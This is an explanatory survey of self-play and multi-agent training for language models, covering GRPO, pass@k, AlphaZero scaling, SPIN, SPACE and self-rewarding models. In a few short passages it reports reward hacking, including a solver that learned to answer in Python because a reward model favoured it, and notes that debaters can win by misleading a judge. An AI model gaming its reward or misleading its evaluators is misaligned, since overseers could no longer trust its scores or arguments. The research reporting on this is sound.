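# Self-play and multi-agent training of language models since 2024, and how predictable their gains have been

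## What are self-play and multi-agent training of language models?

In self-play, an AI system learns from interacting with copies of itself, earlier versions of itself, or itself in another role. In multi-agent training, which overlaps with self-play, two or more models or roles interact and are then updated based on how the interaction went. Conversations between finished models do not count as multi-agent training if they do not change any of the models.

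Self-play became famous through board games. Since 2024, researchers have applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The main attraction is that a model that could make its own tasks, or be its own opponent, might not run out of training material. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPADE* that good human text is finite and that training tasks with checkable outcomes are now the scarce resource. Most of the public evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Liu and colleagues presented their 30-billion-parameter model as a step beyond the usual small models.

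### Learning from reward

A language model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Reinforcement learning then trains this model, called the base model, by trial and error. The model writes several answers to one question, the answers are scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more probable.

A widely used procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each answer with the others in its own group. If *G* answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the "advantage" of answer *i* decides in which direction and how hard the training pushes it:

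$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 four times and writes 408, 398, 418 and 428. The right answer, 408, earns 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so 408 has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. Training on these advantages makes 408 somewhat more likely next time. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) describes this weakness for tasks that are too easy or too hard. Much of the design of self-play follows from the fact that a task is useful only while the model sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes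 fails.

The score can come from people, from a second model that imitates people's preferences, or from an objective check such as running code or comparing with a known answer. A score from an objective check is called a verifiable reward, and the program or model that decides whether an answer is correct is called the verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant method for training reasoning models after their initial text training.

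*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, reports a large gain from simple rule-based rewards. The company trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled answers per question. A rule compared each final mathematical answer with the known one, test cases checked the programs, and an equally weighted reward checked the format. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score should measure. This training was not self-play, because the known answers came from outside the model and the model did not play against or with another player.

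Objective checks can also miss problems. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

### Better odds or new abilities?

A model that answers 30% of questions correctly may know 30% of the material cold, or it may be able to reach nearly all of it once in a while. The measure that separates these cases is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of *k* attempts solves. A problem with a one-in-ten chance of success contributes 0.10 to pass@1 but 0.88 to pass@20. The standard estimate, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), takes *n* answers to a problem, of which *c* are correct, and computes the chance that a random *k* of them include a correct one:

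$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 10 answers and 3 correct, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.7², gives 0.51, and on average it errs low.)

Training can raise pass@1 without raising pass@k. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over many answers but not pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found more generally, across several model families, that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models, and that training had lost some of the base models' other paths. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on a 14-billion-parameter model in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem.

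Other results are mixed. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. This suggests that training can add new abilities, but a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256, so the base model may already have been able to solve these problems occasionally. On tasks with many steps, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained models were consistently ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. Whether training adds new abilities probably depends on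 the task and on how long the training runs. A gain in single-attempt accuracy from self-play is not enough to show a new ability.

### AlphaZero, the model case

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, began with a neural network whose parameters were random and gave it no knowledge of the game beyond the rules. For any position the network outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of the final result. A tree search uses these to explore possible continuations and returns improved move probabilities, **π**. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then give a score *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.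 Training reduces

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's moves towards the search's, and the third keeps the parameters θ small. The updated network then plays the next games.

The opponent in this loop is always about as good as the learner, so the games are neither too hard nor too easy. As the learner improves, the opponent does too, and the games get harder without anyone designing a curriculum. The rules determine the winner of every game unambiguously, and applying them takes almost no computation.

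DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's self-play games and 64 to train its networks, and the chess version played itself 44 million times, according to VentureBeat. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In the later full evaluation, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported 155 wins and six losses against Stockfish in 1,000 games.

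AlphaZero did not show transfer, meaning improvement on tasks outside the training. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Transfer matters more for language models, because a chess program can succeed by playing only chess, but a language model that gets better only at its training game is not much use.

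### What changes with language

Even Go has to be adapted before a program can learn it through self-play. The roboticist Eric Jang explains in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that human players end a game by agreeing that it is over and which stones belong to whom, whereas Go programs use a rule set that requires no agreement. Language has no equivalent rule set. The range of possible tasks is unlimited, and no program can determine with certainty whether a summary or a piece of advice is good.

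Language models also get a less detailed learning signal than AlphaGo did. Patel notes that AlphaGo's search suggests a better choice at every move, while ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model has to identify which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer. Liu and colleagues say that self-play at this scale is often unstable, and that a model without outside material cannot set challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its own errors.

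Kuba and colleagues trained one model in two roles, a proposer that invents tasks and a solver that attempts them. A separate reward model scored the answers, and the proposer received a higher reward when the solver's average score was lower. If the solver averages 0.9 on one question and 0.3 on another, the overall average is 0.6, and the proposer's advantages are −0.3 and +0.3. Under this rule, a question that nobody could answer well would bring the proposer the highest reward. A penalty for drifting from the original model held back meaningless questions, but some runs still ended in nonsense. With one reward model, the solver began answering most requests in the programming language Python, whether or not that helped, because those answers scored well. A collapse is a fall in real performance during training, often while the training reward still rises. Kuba and colleagues added a score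 for the quality of the exchange to both roles' rewards, and then found that they could continue training effectively indefinitely.

Most researchers have worked in conditions closer to AlphaZero's, where the rules of the game determine who won. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes that most work on language self-play concerns code and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically and reliably.

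### Who plays whom

In the simplest arrangement, a model trains against its own earlier answers. It may learn to prefer human-written answers to its earlier ones, or it may grade its own answers and train on the highest-graded ones.

Proposer–solver training adds a proposer, also called a challenger, conjecturer or questioner, which creates new tasks for the solver. One model can play all the roles, as in *SPELL* (2025) for long documents, or two models can start out identical and then train separately. Some earlier systems trained only the solver, but *Search Self-play* (2025) argues that a fixed proposer cannot keep pace with a solver that is learning.

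Language models can also play actual games. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and the rules again determine who won. However, a model may become very good at a word game without that skill transferring to other tasks.

Bargaining is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose a seller will accept anything above $60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves them $40 better off in total, but they disagree about how to split the $40, and neither gains anything if the talks fail. In such a game, it is unclear what it would mean for a model to beat a copy of itself. Two copies can also learn habits that work with each other but would fail with an unfamiliar partner.

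In debate, two copies of a model defend opposing answers, and a person or weaker model judges which is right. The contest is zero-sum between the debaters, but the winner is decided by the judge rather than by fixed rules, so a debater can win by misleading the judge. Researchers hope the other debater will expose the misleading argument.

In cooperative training, agents work toward a common goal rather than compete. For example, a planner, a programmer and a tester might share one reward for a finished piece of software. The shared reward does not show how much each agent contributed.

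These categories overlap. Kuba and colleagues had a proposer and solver play a zero-sum game, then added the quality score, which rewarded both players.

### What "predictable" can mean

A gain can be predictable in three senses, and it can pass the test for one while failing another. It passes the curve test if a curve fitted to early training predicts the later result. It passes the forecast test if someone published its direction and rough size beforehand. It passes the kind test if someone foresaw what sort of skill would appear.

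In an invented example, a laboratory trains a model on algebra problems that the model wrote itself. Accuracy on a separate test is 30% at the start, 38% after 500 steps and 42% after 1,000. A curve that closes half the remaining distance to 46% every 500 steps fits all three points and gives 45.75% at step 3,000. Many other curves would also fit those points, so the fit alone proves little. The laboratory then measures 45.5% at step 3,000, so the gain passes the curve test. But the only published forecast was a gain of two or three points, and the actual gain was over 15, so it fails the forecast test. If most of the gain came from a habit of substituting each solution back into the equation, which nobody had mentioned beforehand, it also fails the kind test.

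Suppose instead that someone had published a forecast of a 15-point gain, and that accuracy stayed at 31% for 2,000 steps before climbing to 45%. The forecast would have been within one point of the actual gain, even though nobody could have predicted that gain from the early curve.

Both problems have occurred in real training runs. At step 8,200 of the R1-Zero training, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of an answer, and performance jumped. A curve fitted to the first 8,000 steps would have missed the jump, even though the company's own decision caused it. After three days of self-play, AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which learned only Go, won 100 games to none against an earlier version that had beaten a champion. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) described expert observers as stunned, since one would have expected the program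 to search blindly more or less forever. The shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu remarked that AlphaZero moved its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory, and stayed in control. Someone could have predicted AlphaZero's shogi rating without foreseeing that it would play this way.

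## What did researchers expect self-play to do for language models?

A gain can pass the forecast test only if someone made a forecast beforehand. Several people wrote about what self-play might do for language models, some of them years before there were results. They disagreed about whether a model that learns from its own output would improve at all, and most gave reasons rather than numerical predictions.

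### Compute in place of data

Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, made the optimistic case for self-play in a 2018 talk (*Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*, Hart, 2018). He said that self-play converts compute into data, which is harder to get, and that it keeps tasks at the right difficulty, as it did for AlphaZero. He saw basically no bound on how complex behaviour could become in an environment that was set up just right. He also asked, speculatively, whether this could lead all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

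In an undated abstract for a talk, *Meta Learning and Self Play*, Sutskever promised "a potentially indefinite incentive for improvement". This is a weaker claim than indefinite improvement, because two equally matched players can both be stuck even though they always have a reason to get better. His examples were backgammon, Go, a video game and simulated wrestlers, none of which involved language.

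Self-play became more attractive as language model training used up the good text on the internet. Logan Zoellner commented on Hobson's forum post *A Data limited future* (2022) that self-play allows for "literally limitless amounts of data". In late 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* set out both sides as a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The sceptic estimates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more data than seems to exist, and doubts that self-play can fill the gap. The sceptic adds that searching over human thought would take far more compute than searching over Go moves.

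The believer replies that once a model gets a hard task right one time in 100, training can reward that success until the rate is 10 in 100 and then 90, and the model can move on to a harder task. Training with verifiable rewards does work roughly like this, but the believer does not explain where the harder tasks will come from. Patel also reported that almost all the researchers he talked to at the big AI companies were "quite confident" of getting self-play to work, but they would not tell him why. It is hard to give their confidence much weight, and the sceptic points out that some of them had a financial interest in being right.

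Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar prediction in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a language model in training skims a mathematics textbook at great speed, whereas a student reads a few pages, tries the problems, fails and tries again. AlphaGo had learned first by imitating human experts and then by playing itself, and he called finding an equivalent of the second step for language models a key research problem. His base case was that the companies would solve it, because deep learning had overcome every earlier supposed barrier. He also saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall, and he expected the gaps between companies to widen as some found a solution and others did not. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's broader case for imminent AGI rested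 on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

### Models that learn from their own text

The pessimistic prediction has a simple statistical basis. Suppose one in every 1,000 words that a model writes is "heron", and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000 of those words. The chance that "heron" never appears in the sample is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If it does not appear, a model that copies the frequencies in its sample will never write it, and neither will any of its successors. The frequencies of the other words also drift randomly, and any word whose frequency falls to zero is lost for good. After enough rounds, the models in this simplified example write only one word. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this kind of degeneration model collapse, and published the best-known account of it in *Nature* in July 2024.

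The strict form of this argument does not apply to most self-play. When a verifier rejects wrong answers, the next model learns from a filtered sample of the previous model's output, and the verifier's decisions add information that the model did not have. But checking answers does not keep the questions varied. A proposer could write the same sort of algebra problem ten thousand times, and the solver could get every one right.

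Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind treated variety as a separate requirement. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considered a closed system, one that takes in nothing from outside, and set three conditions for an agent in it to keep improving:

- **Feedback:** the learning signal must carry enough information and must stay in line with what an outside observer actually wants.
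- **Coverage:** the agent must keep generating experience across everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** the agent must have enough capacity and compute.

Schaul expected scale to be a temporary problem if compute kept growing, and he saw no limit other than resources if all three conditions held. His view of current practice was fairly close to the pessimists', and he thought that preventing drift, collapse or narrowing might be "highly non-trivial".

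Later evidence supports the narrow prediction. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) found that naive repeated training on a model's own text did not improve its text prediction or task performance at any model size they tried.

### A win condition for reasoning

Patel's sceptic also objected that novel reasoning has no equivalent of the win condition AlphaGo had. On this view, self-play should work where a program can check the answer and hardly anywhere else.

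Supporters of self-play reply that a model only has to be better at judging reasoning than at producing it, just as someone might find a hole in a proof they could never have written. That may be enough at first, but it is less clear that it remains enough, because training pushes the solver towards whatever the judge gets wrong, as with the Python answers that Kuba and colleagues saw.

Schaul considered the available kinds of feedback and found none sufficient for a closed system. Predicting the next token ties the model to real text but cannot take it beyond that text. Human preferences are the right target, but collecting them requires people outside the system. A learned reward model can replace those people, but the agent can exploit it.

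In Schaul's hypothetical mathematics system, an observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The agent earns +1 for each new proof of a listed statement that passes Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. It can also write and store its own lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones). Over time it learns to write more reusable lemmas and proves more of the list, until it eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis. Schaul conceded that the example avoids most of the difficulty about feedback, because Lean does not accept invalid proofs.

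For everything else, Schaul proposed many narrow games in place of one universal one. Each "language game" has rules that a program can express and gives each player a score at the end. A reliable score is easier to design for one negotiation game than for good thinking in general. A "meta-critic" then decides which games to keep, and can do so after the agent has played them for a while. Schaul thought this decision would need less precise judgment, though someone still has to be able to recognise a net improvement.

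### Why zero-sum play should settle down

The expectation that competitive games would be stable comes from mathematics. Take a game with two players and a finite list of possible strategies, and let each player mix those strategies at random in any proportions. Write $u(x, y)$ for the first player's average payoff when the players use the mixtures $x$ and $y$. The game is zero-sum, so the second player gets $-u(x, y)$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

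$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v$$

The first player therefore has a mixed strategy that gives an average payoff of at least $v$ against any opponent, and the second player has one that limits the first player's average payoff to at most $v$. These two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to play each move at random a third of the time.

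Whether self-play finds the equilibrium depends on how the players learn. A player's regret is the extra payoff per round that the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. Suppose that after $T$ rounds each player's regret is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of the mixtures they used. Then

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} u(x_t,y_t) \le \varepsilon$$

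$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} u(x_t,y_t) - \min_y u(\bar x,y) \le \varepsilon$$

Adding the two lines cancels the sums:

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) - \min_y u(\bar x,y) \le 2\varepsilon$$

So neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by departing from the average strategies. If regret shrinks towards zero, the averages approach an equilibrium.

The sums cancel only because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In bargaining the players' payoffs don't offset each other this way, so low regret no longer brings the average strategies close to an equilibrium. Bargaining can also have many equilibria. In the bicycle sale from the previous section, where the seller will accept no less than $60 and the buyer will pay up to $100, one pair of models may learn to insist on $70. The seller does best to accept $70 from a buyer who never goes higher, and the buyer does best to pay $70 to a seller who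 never goes lower. Another pair may settle on $90 in the same way. If the $90 seller is then paired with the $70 buyer, they never make a deal. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because an equilibrium strategy from one training run is still safe against a player from another.

Language-model training does not meet the conditions of the proof very well. There is no general guarantee that regret will shrink, and developers normally use the latest model rather than an average of all its versions. This second difference matters in rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that always trains to beat its latest copy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version always beats the one before it, but none is better overall than the first, and only the average over the whole cycle is the equilibrium.

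The theorem also does not show whether the equilibrium is worth reaching. Kuba and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that self-play effectively solves competitive games in which the players have the same possible actions. Their proposer and solver played such a game, but a proposer that generates only unanswerable questions could be in equilibrium with a solver that fails them all.

### How far the skills would spread

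In 2018 Sutskever hoped skills learned in self-play would be useful elsewhere. He described simulated sumo wrestlers that had learned only by fighting each other. When researchers removed the opponent and pushed the remaining wrestler with large random forces, it kept its balance fairly well because opponents had shoved it in training. He wanted to take such an agent out of its game and fine-tune it for a useful task, and said nobody had done so yet.

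By November 2025 he was less hopeful. He told Patel that self-play, at least in its older form of agents competing with each other, is "too narrow" and good only for negotiation, conflict, certain social skills and strategising. This assessment is unusually specific, but he gave it after the first results with language models, so it doesn't count as a forecast of them. He thought self-play was now being used in other adversarial setups, such as debate and models that look for mistakes in another model's work. He also suggested that agents that can see each other's approaches to a problem would have an incentive to try different ones, which might make their ideas more varied.

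Two years earlier, Patel's sceptic had raised a different doubt, that reinforcement learning and self-play bring out abilities a model already has, and that nobody had shown they add new ones. Researchers can test this, at least roughly, with the pass@k measure.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that training two debaters to win would help a weaker judge find the truth. Schaul lists debate among existing language games.

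### Smooth curves on small boards

The best numerical evidence came from board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board. He used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and measured the models' strength in Elo points, a rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

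In Jones's experiments with Hex, the best Elo rating achievable rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, over the range in which models were improving. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and these predictions quickly became more accurate as he included more small boards. Jones had wondered whether he would see "spikes", where a model suddenly grasped some key idea. He found none, but warned that this might be peculiar to Hex and that Elo ratings are useless in games like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

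Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same smooth shape in Connect Four and Pentago, a game of getting five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. If players *i* and *j* trained with compute $C_i$ and $C_j$, and both used networks of the best size for their budget, the expected score of player *i* was

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + (C_j / C_i)^{\alpha}}$$

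where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.55 in both games. For network size, with ample training, the corresponding exponents were 0.88 and 0.87. The curves flattened only when the programs came close to perfect play.

Neumann and Gros used Jones's data to work out an exponent of about 1.3 for Hex, and they could not explain why it was so much higher than the exponent for Connect Four. A player with twice its opponent's compute would score about 59% in Connect Four and 71% in Hex. Extrapolating from Hex to Connect Four would have predicted the right shape of curve, but with more than twice the true slope.

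Even the shape of the scaling curve does not hold in every game. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and the board game Oware, larger networks improved up to a point and then abruptly got worse. These networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings. The likely cause is how often different positions come up. Connect Four games start from the same position and spread out, so early positions are the most common. Checkers and Oware games converge on a fairly small set of endings, which makes some late positions very common too. The larger networks became more accurate on these late positions but less accurate on early ones, which matter more.

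Nobody would have predicted that drop from the smaller networks. It suggests that a smooth curve for language models may depend on what the training data contains, which self-play changes during training.

Aschenbrenner used one board-game result to forecast what longer thinking time, rather than self-play, might do for language models. Jones had found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more compute at the time of play. If something similar held for language models, Aschenbrenner wrote, letting them think 10,000 times longer might help as much as about 1,000 times more initial training.

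### Which expectations could turn out wrong?

Sutskever's claim that there is no bound is almost impossible to refute because it applies only if the environment is set up just right, so someone can always blame the setup when a run stalls. Schaul's conditions have the same weakness unless researchers measure feedback and coverage before they see whether the model improves.

None of these writers estimated how much self-play would improve a language model. Patel gave odds of 70% to 30%, but on whether scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040. We can therefore use the forecasts to check the direction of most gains, but very little about their size. The predictions about unfiltered training, checkable answers and narrow skills are the easiest to test because each rules out a specific result.

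| Expectation | Who held it | Date | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains continue as long as compute does | Sutskever, given the right setup; Aschenbrenner, as a base case | 2018; June 2024 | A lasting plateau despite more compute, accurate feedback and varied tasks |
| Models trained on their own unfiltered text get worse | Shumailov and colleagues; Schaul, as a risk | July 2024; November 2024 | Steady gains over many rounds with no filter and no outside data |
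| Gains appear where answers can be checked and hardly elsewhere | Patel's sceptic; Schaul, in part | Late 2023; November 2024 | Large gains in writing or advice that independent readers confirm |
| Zero-sum play is stable and bargaining is not | An inference from game theory; Kuba and colleagues, for competitive games only | 1928; September 2025 | Zero-sum runs that cycle or collapse, or separately trained bargainers that reliably reach good deals |
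| Training brings out old abilities and adds no new ones | Patel's sceptic | Late 2023 | Solved problems that the base model cannot solve in a very large number of attempts |
| Skills from competitive play stay narrow | Sutskever | November 2025 | Better mathematics after training only on a competitive game |
| Training debaters to win helps a judge | Irving and colleagues | 2018 | Judges who are no more accurate with trained debaters than with untrained ones |
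| Performance rises smoothly with compute | Jones and Neumann and Gros, for board games | 2021; 2022 | Jumps or drops far from a curve fitted to earlier results |

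## What happens when a model trains against its own earlier answers?

In January 2024, two research groups published methods that train a language model on comparisons between answers, some or all written by the model itself. One method came with a theorem about where its training has to stop, and that prediction can be compared with measured scores, unlike the looser forecasts of the time.

### SPIN: telling the model's answers from human ones

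*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called SPIN. It starts with a model that has already learned to imitate a set of human-written answers, and it reuses that set. In each round, the current model answers the same prompts, and a new version trains to tell the human answers from the current model's. The new version then writes the answers for the next round.

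There are two players in this game. One tries to spot the model's answers, and the other tries to write answers that pass as human. Both are the same model at different stages, and a single loss trains them:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(s)=\log(1+e^{-s})$$

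Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the human answer and *y′* is the current model's answer. The current model's parameters $\theta_t$ stay fixed while the new parameters $\theta$ change. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the human answer is under the new model than under the current one, and the second does the same for the current model's answer. The function $\ell$ turns the difference into a penalty that shrinks towards zero as the difference grows. The number $\lambda$ sets how much a given change in probability counts, and a larger $\lambda$ leads to smaller changes in each round.

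At the start of each round, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If $\lambda$ is 1 and training makes the human answer twice as probable and the predecessor's answer half as probable, the difference between the logarithms is 2 log 2 and the loss falls to 0.22.

### Why SPIN has a ceiling

Chen and colleagues proved that a model whose answers have the same distribution as the human ones is already at the minimum of this loss. In that case *y* and *y′* are interchangeable. If a change to the model produces a difference of *s* for some pair of answers, it produces −*s* for the same pair in the opposite order, which is equally likely to occur. The function $\ell$ is convex (it curves upwards), so

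$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell(s)+\ell(-s)\right] \ge \ell(0) = \log 2$$

For *s* = 1 the average is 0.81, which is higher than 0.69. Any change therefore raises the loss, and training stops. The converse also holds. If the two distributions differ, some value of $\lambda$ allows the model to improve. Both results assume that some setting of the parameters can reproduce the human distribution exactly.

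SPIN has a ceiling that was predictable before any training. Once the model writes like its data, it can learn nothing more from the game. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed set of human answers "inherently imposes a ceiling". But the theorem doesn't give the ceiling in benchmark points, because nobody knows what a perfect imitator of the data would score.

A second theorem describes the path. If each round reaches its minimum, then

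$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto p_t(y\mid x)^{\,1-1/\lambda}\; p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)^{\,1/\lambda}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the first appears 80% of the time in the data but only 20% of the time in the model's output. With $\lambda = 2$, the model's share rises to 50%, 67%, 74% and 77% over successive rounds, each gain roughly half the one before. With $\lambda$ below one half, the same formula overshoots the target by more each round, so training is not guaranteed to reach the ceiling, even though a model already there would stay there.

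### What SPIN gained in each round

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a version of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, that had already been trained on the UltraChat dialogues. They used 50,000 prompts from the same collection. The paper describes the UltraChat answers as human, but OpenAI's models wrote them, so in practice SPIN could at best teach the model to match another model's writing.

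The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with successive gains of 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. Repeating ordinary imitation training on the data lowered the score to 57.23. Training for longer on the first round's answers did not match the second round, so the new answers mattered.

These gains come close to passing the curve test. The second gain is about half the first, and if every later gain had also been half the one before, the final score would have been 63.11. But two gains are very little data for fitting a curve, and Chen and colleagues changed the training between rounds. They cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised the setting that corresponds to $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last round. Both changes reduce how far the model moves, which partly explains the tiny final gain.

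New information still helped after SPIN's gains had levelled off. When Chen and colleagues trained the final SPIN model on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, its average score rose by another 0.89 points, more than four times the gain from the last SPIN round. This would be expected if the data had been limiting SPIN's gains.

### Did SPIN reach its ceiling?

If SPIN levels off because the model has matched its data, a different method with the same data and target should level off at about the same score. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a rough test in *SPACE*. They ran SPIN and their own method, also called SPACE, for five rounds each from the original Mistral-7B, with 50,000 UltraChat examples. Over ten benchmarks, SPIN went from 48.42 to 48.57, with a peak of 49.33 in the third round, while SPACE reached 52.43.

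In theory, both methods stop changing the model only when its outputs match the distribution of the data, so SPIN probably stopped improving well short of its best possible result in this test. However, the designers of one method ran the comparison, and a model's benchmark score need not rise steadily as its writing gets closer to UltraChat's. The comparison also casts some doubt on SPIN's original gains. Wang and colleagues measured the original Mistral-7B at 37.68% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned version that Chen and colleagues started from scored only 26.76%, and SPIN raised it to 38.97%. If the two evaluations are comparable, SPIN mostly restored mathematical ability that the earlier fine-tuning had damaged.

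SPIN's instability has a plausible cause. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the new model makes the human answer half as probable and its predecessor's answer one-eighth as probable, the loss improves even though the good answer has become rarer. Wang and colleagues observed this kind of decline: the gap widened during SPIN training while the model's preference for the human answers fell. SPACE scores the two answers separately. With one model answer for each human answer, its loss is

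$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(r(y)\big) + \ell\big(-r(y')\big)\right], \qquad r(u)=\log\frac{p_\theta(u\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(u\mid x)}$$

The first term falls only if the human answer becomes more probable, whatever happens to the other one.

Wang and colleagues also argue that SPIN's loss becomes a constant near the target, so that any parameters count as optimal. This holds when the two answers in a pair are identical, but not when they are different answers drawn from the same distribution, because the convexity argument shows that the loss still penalises every change. Wang and colleagues write the loss as the difference of two penalties, which does become constant, but Chen and colleagues apply one penalty to the difference, so this argument is weaker evidence than the measured decline.

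SPACE itself slowed down after two rounds. Its designers also tried using three and seven model answers for each human one. The extra answers put the model about a point ahead after the first round, but by the third round all three versions averaged between 51.75 and 51.83. This looks like a limit set by the human data, although the standard version did rise to 52.43 in two more rounds, with most of the last gain coming from a single instruction-following benchmark.

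### When the model grades itself

The second method of January 2024 has no fixed target. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each out of 5. It was trained to prefer the highest-graded answer to the lowest-graded one, and the improved model wrote and graded the next set of answers.

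The model was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. It won 9.94% of these comparisons before it began to learn from its own grades, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. Its grading also improved, agreeing with human rankings of two answers 78.7%, 80.4% and 81.7% of the time at the same three points. The largest improvement in grading, from 65.1% to 78.7%, came earlier, from training on the human-based grading examples.

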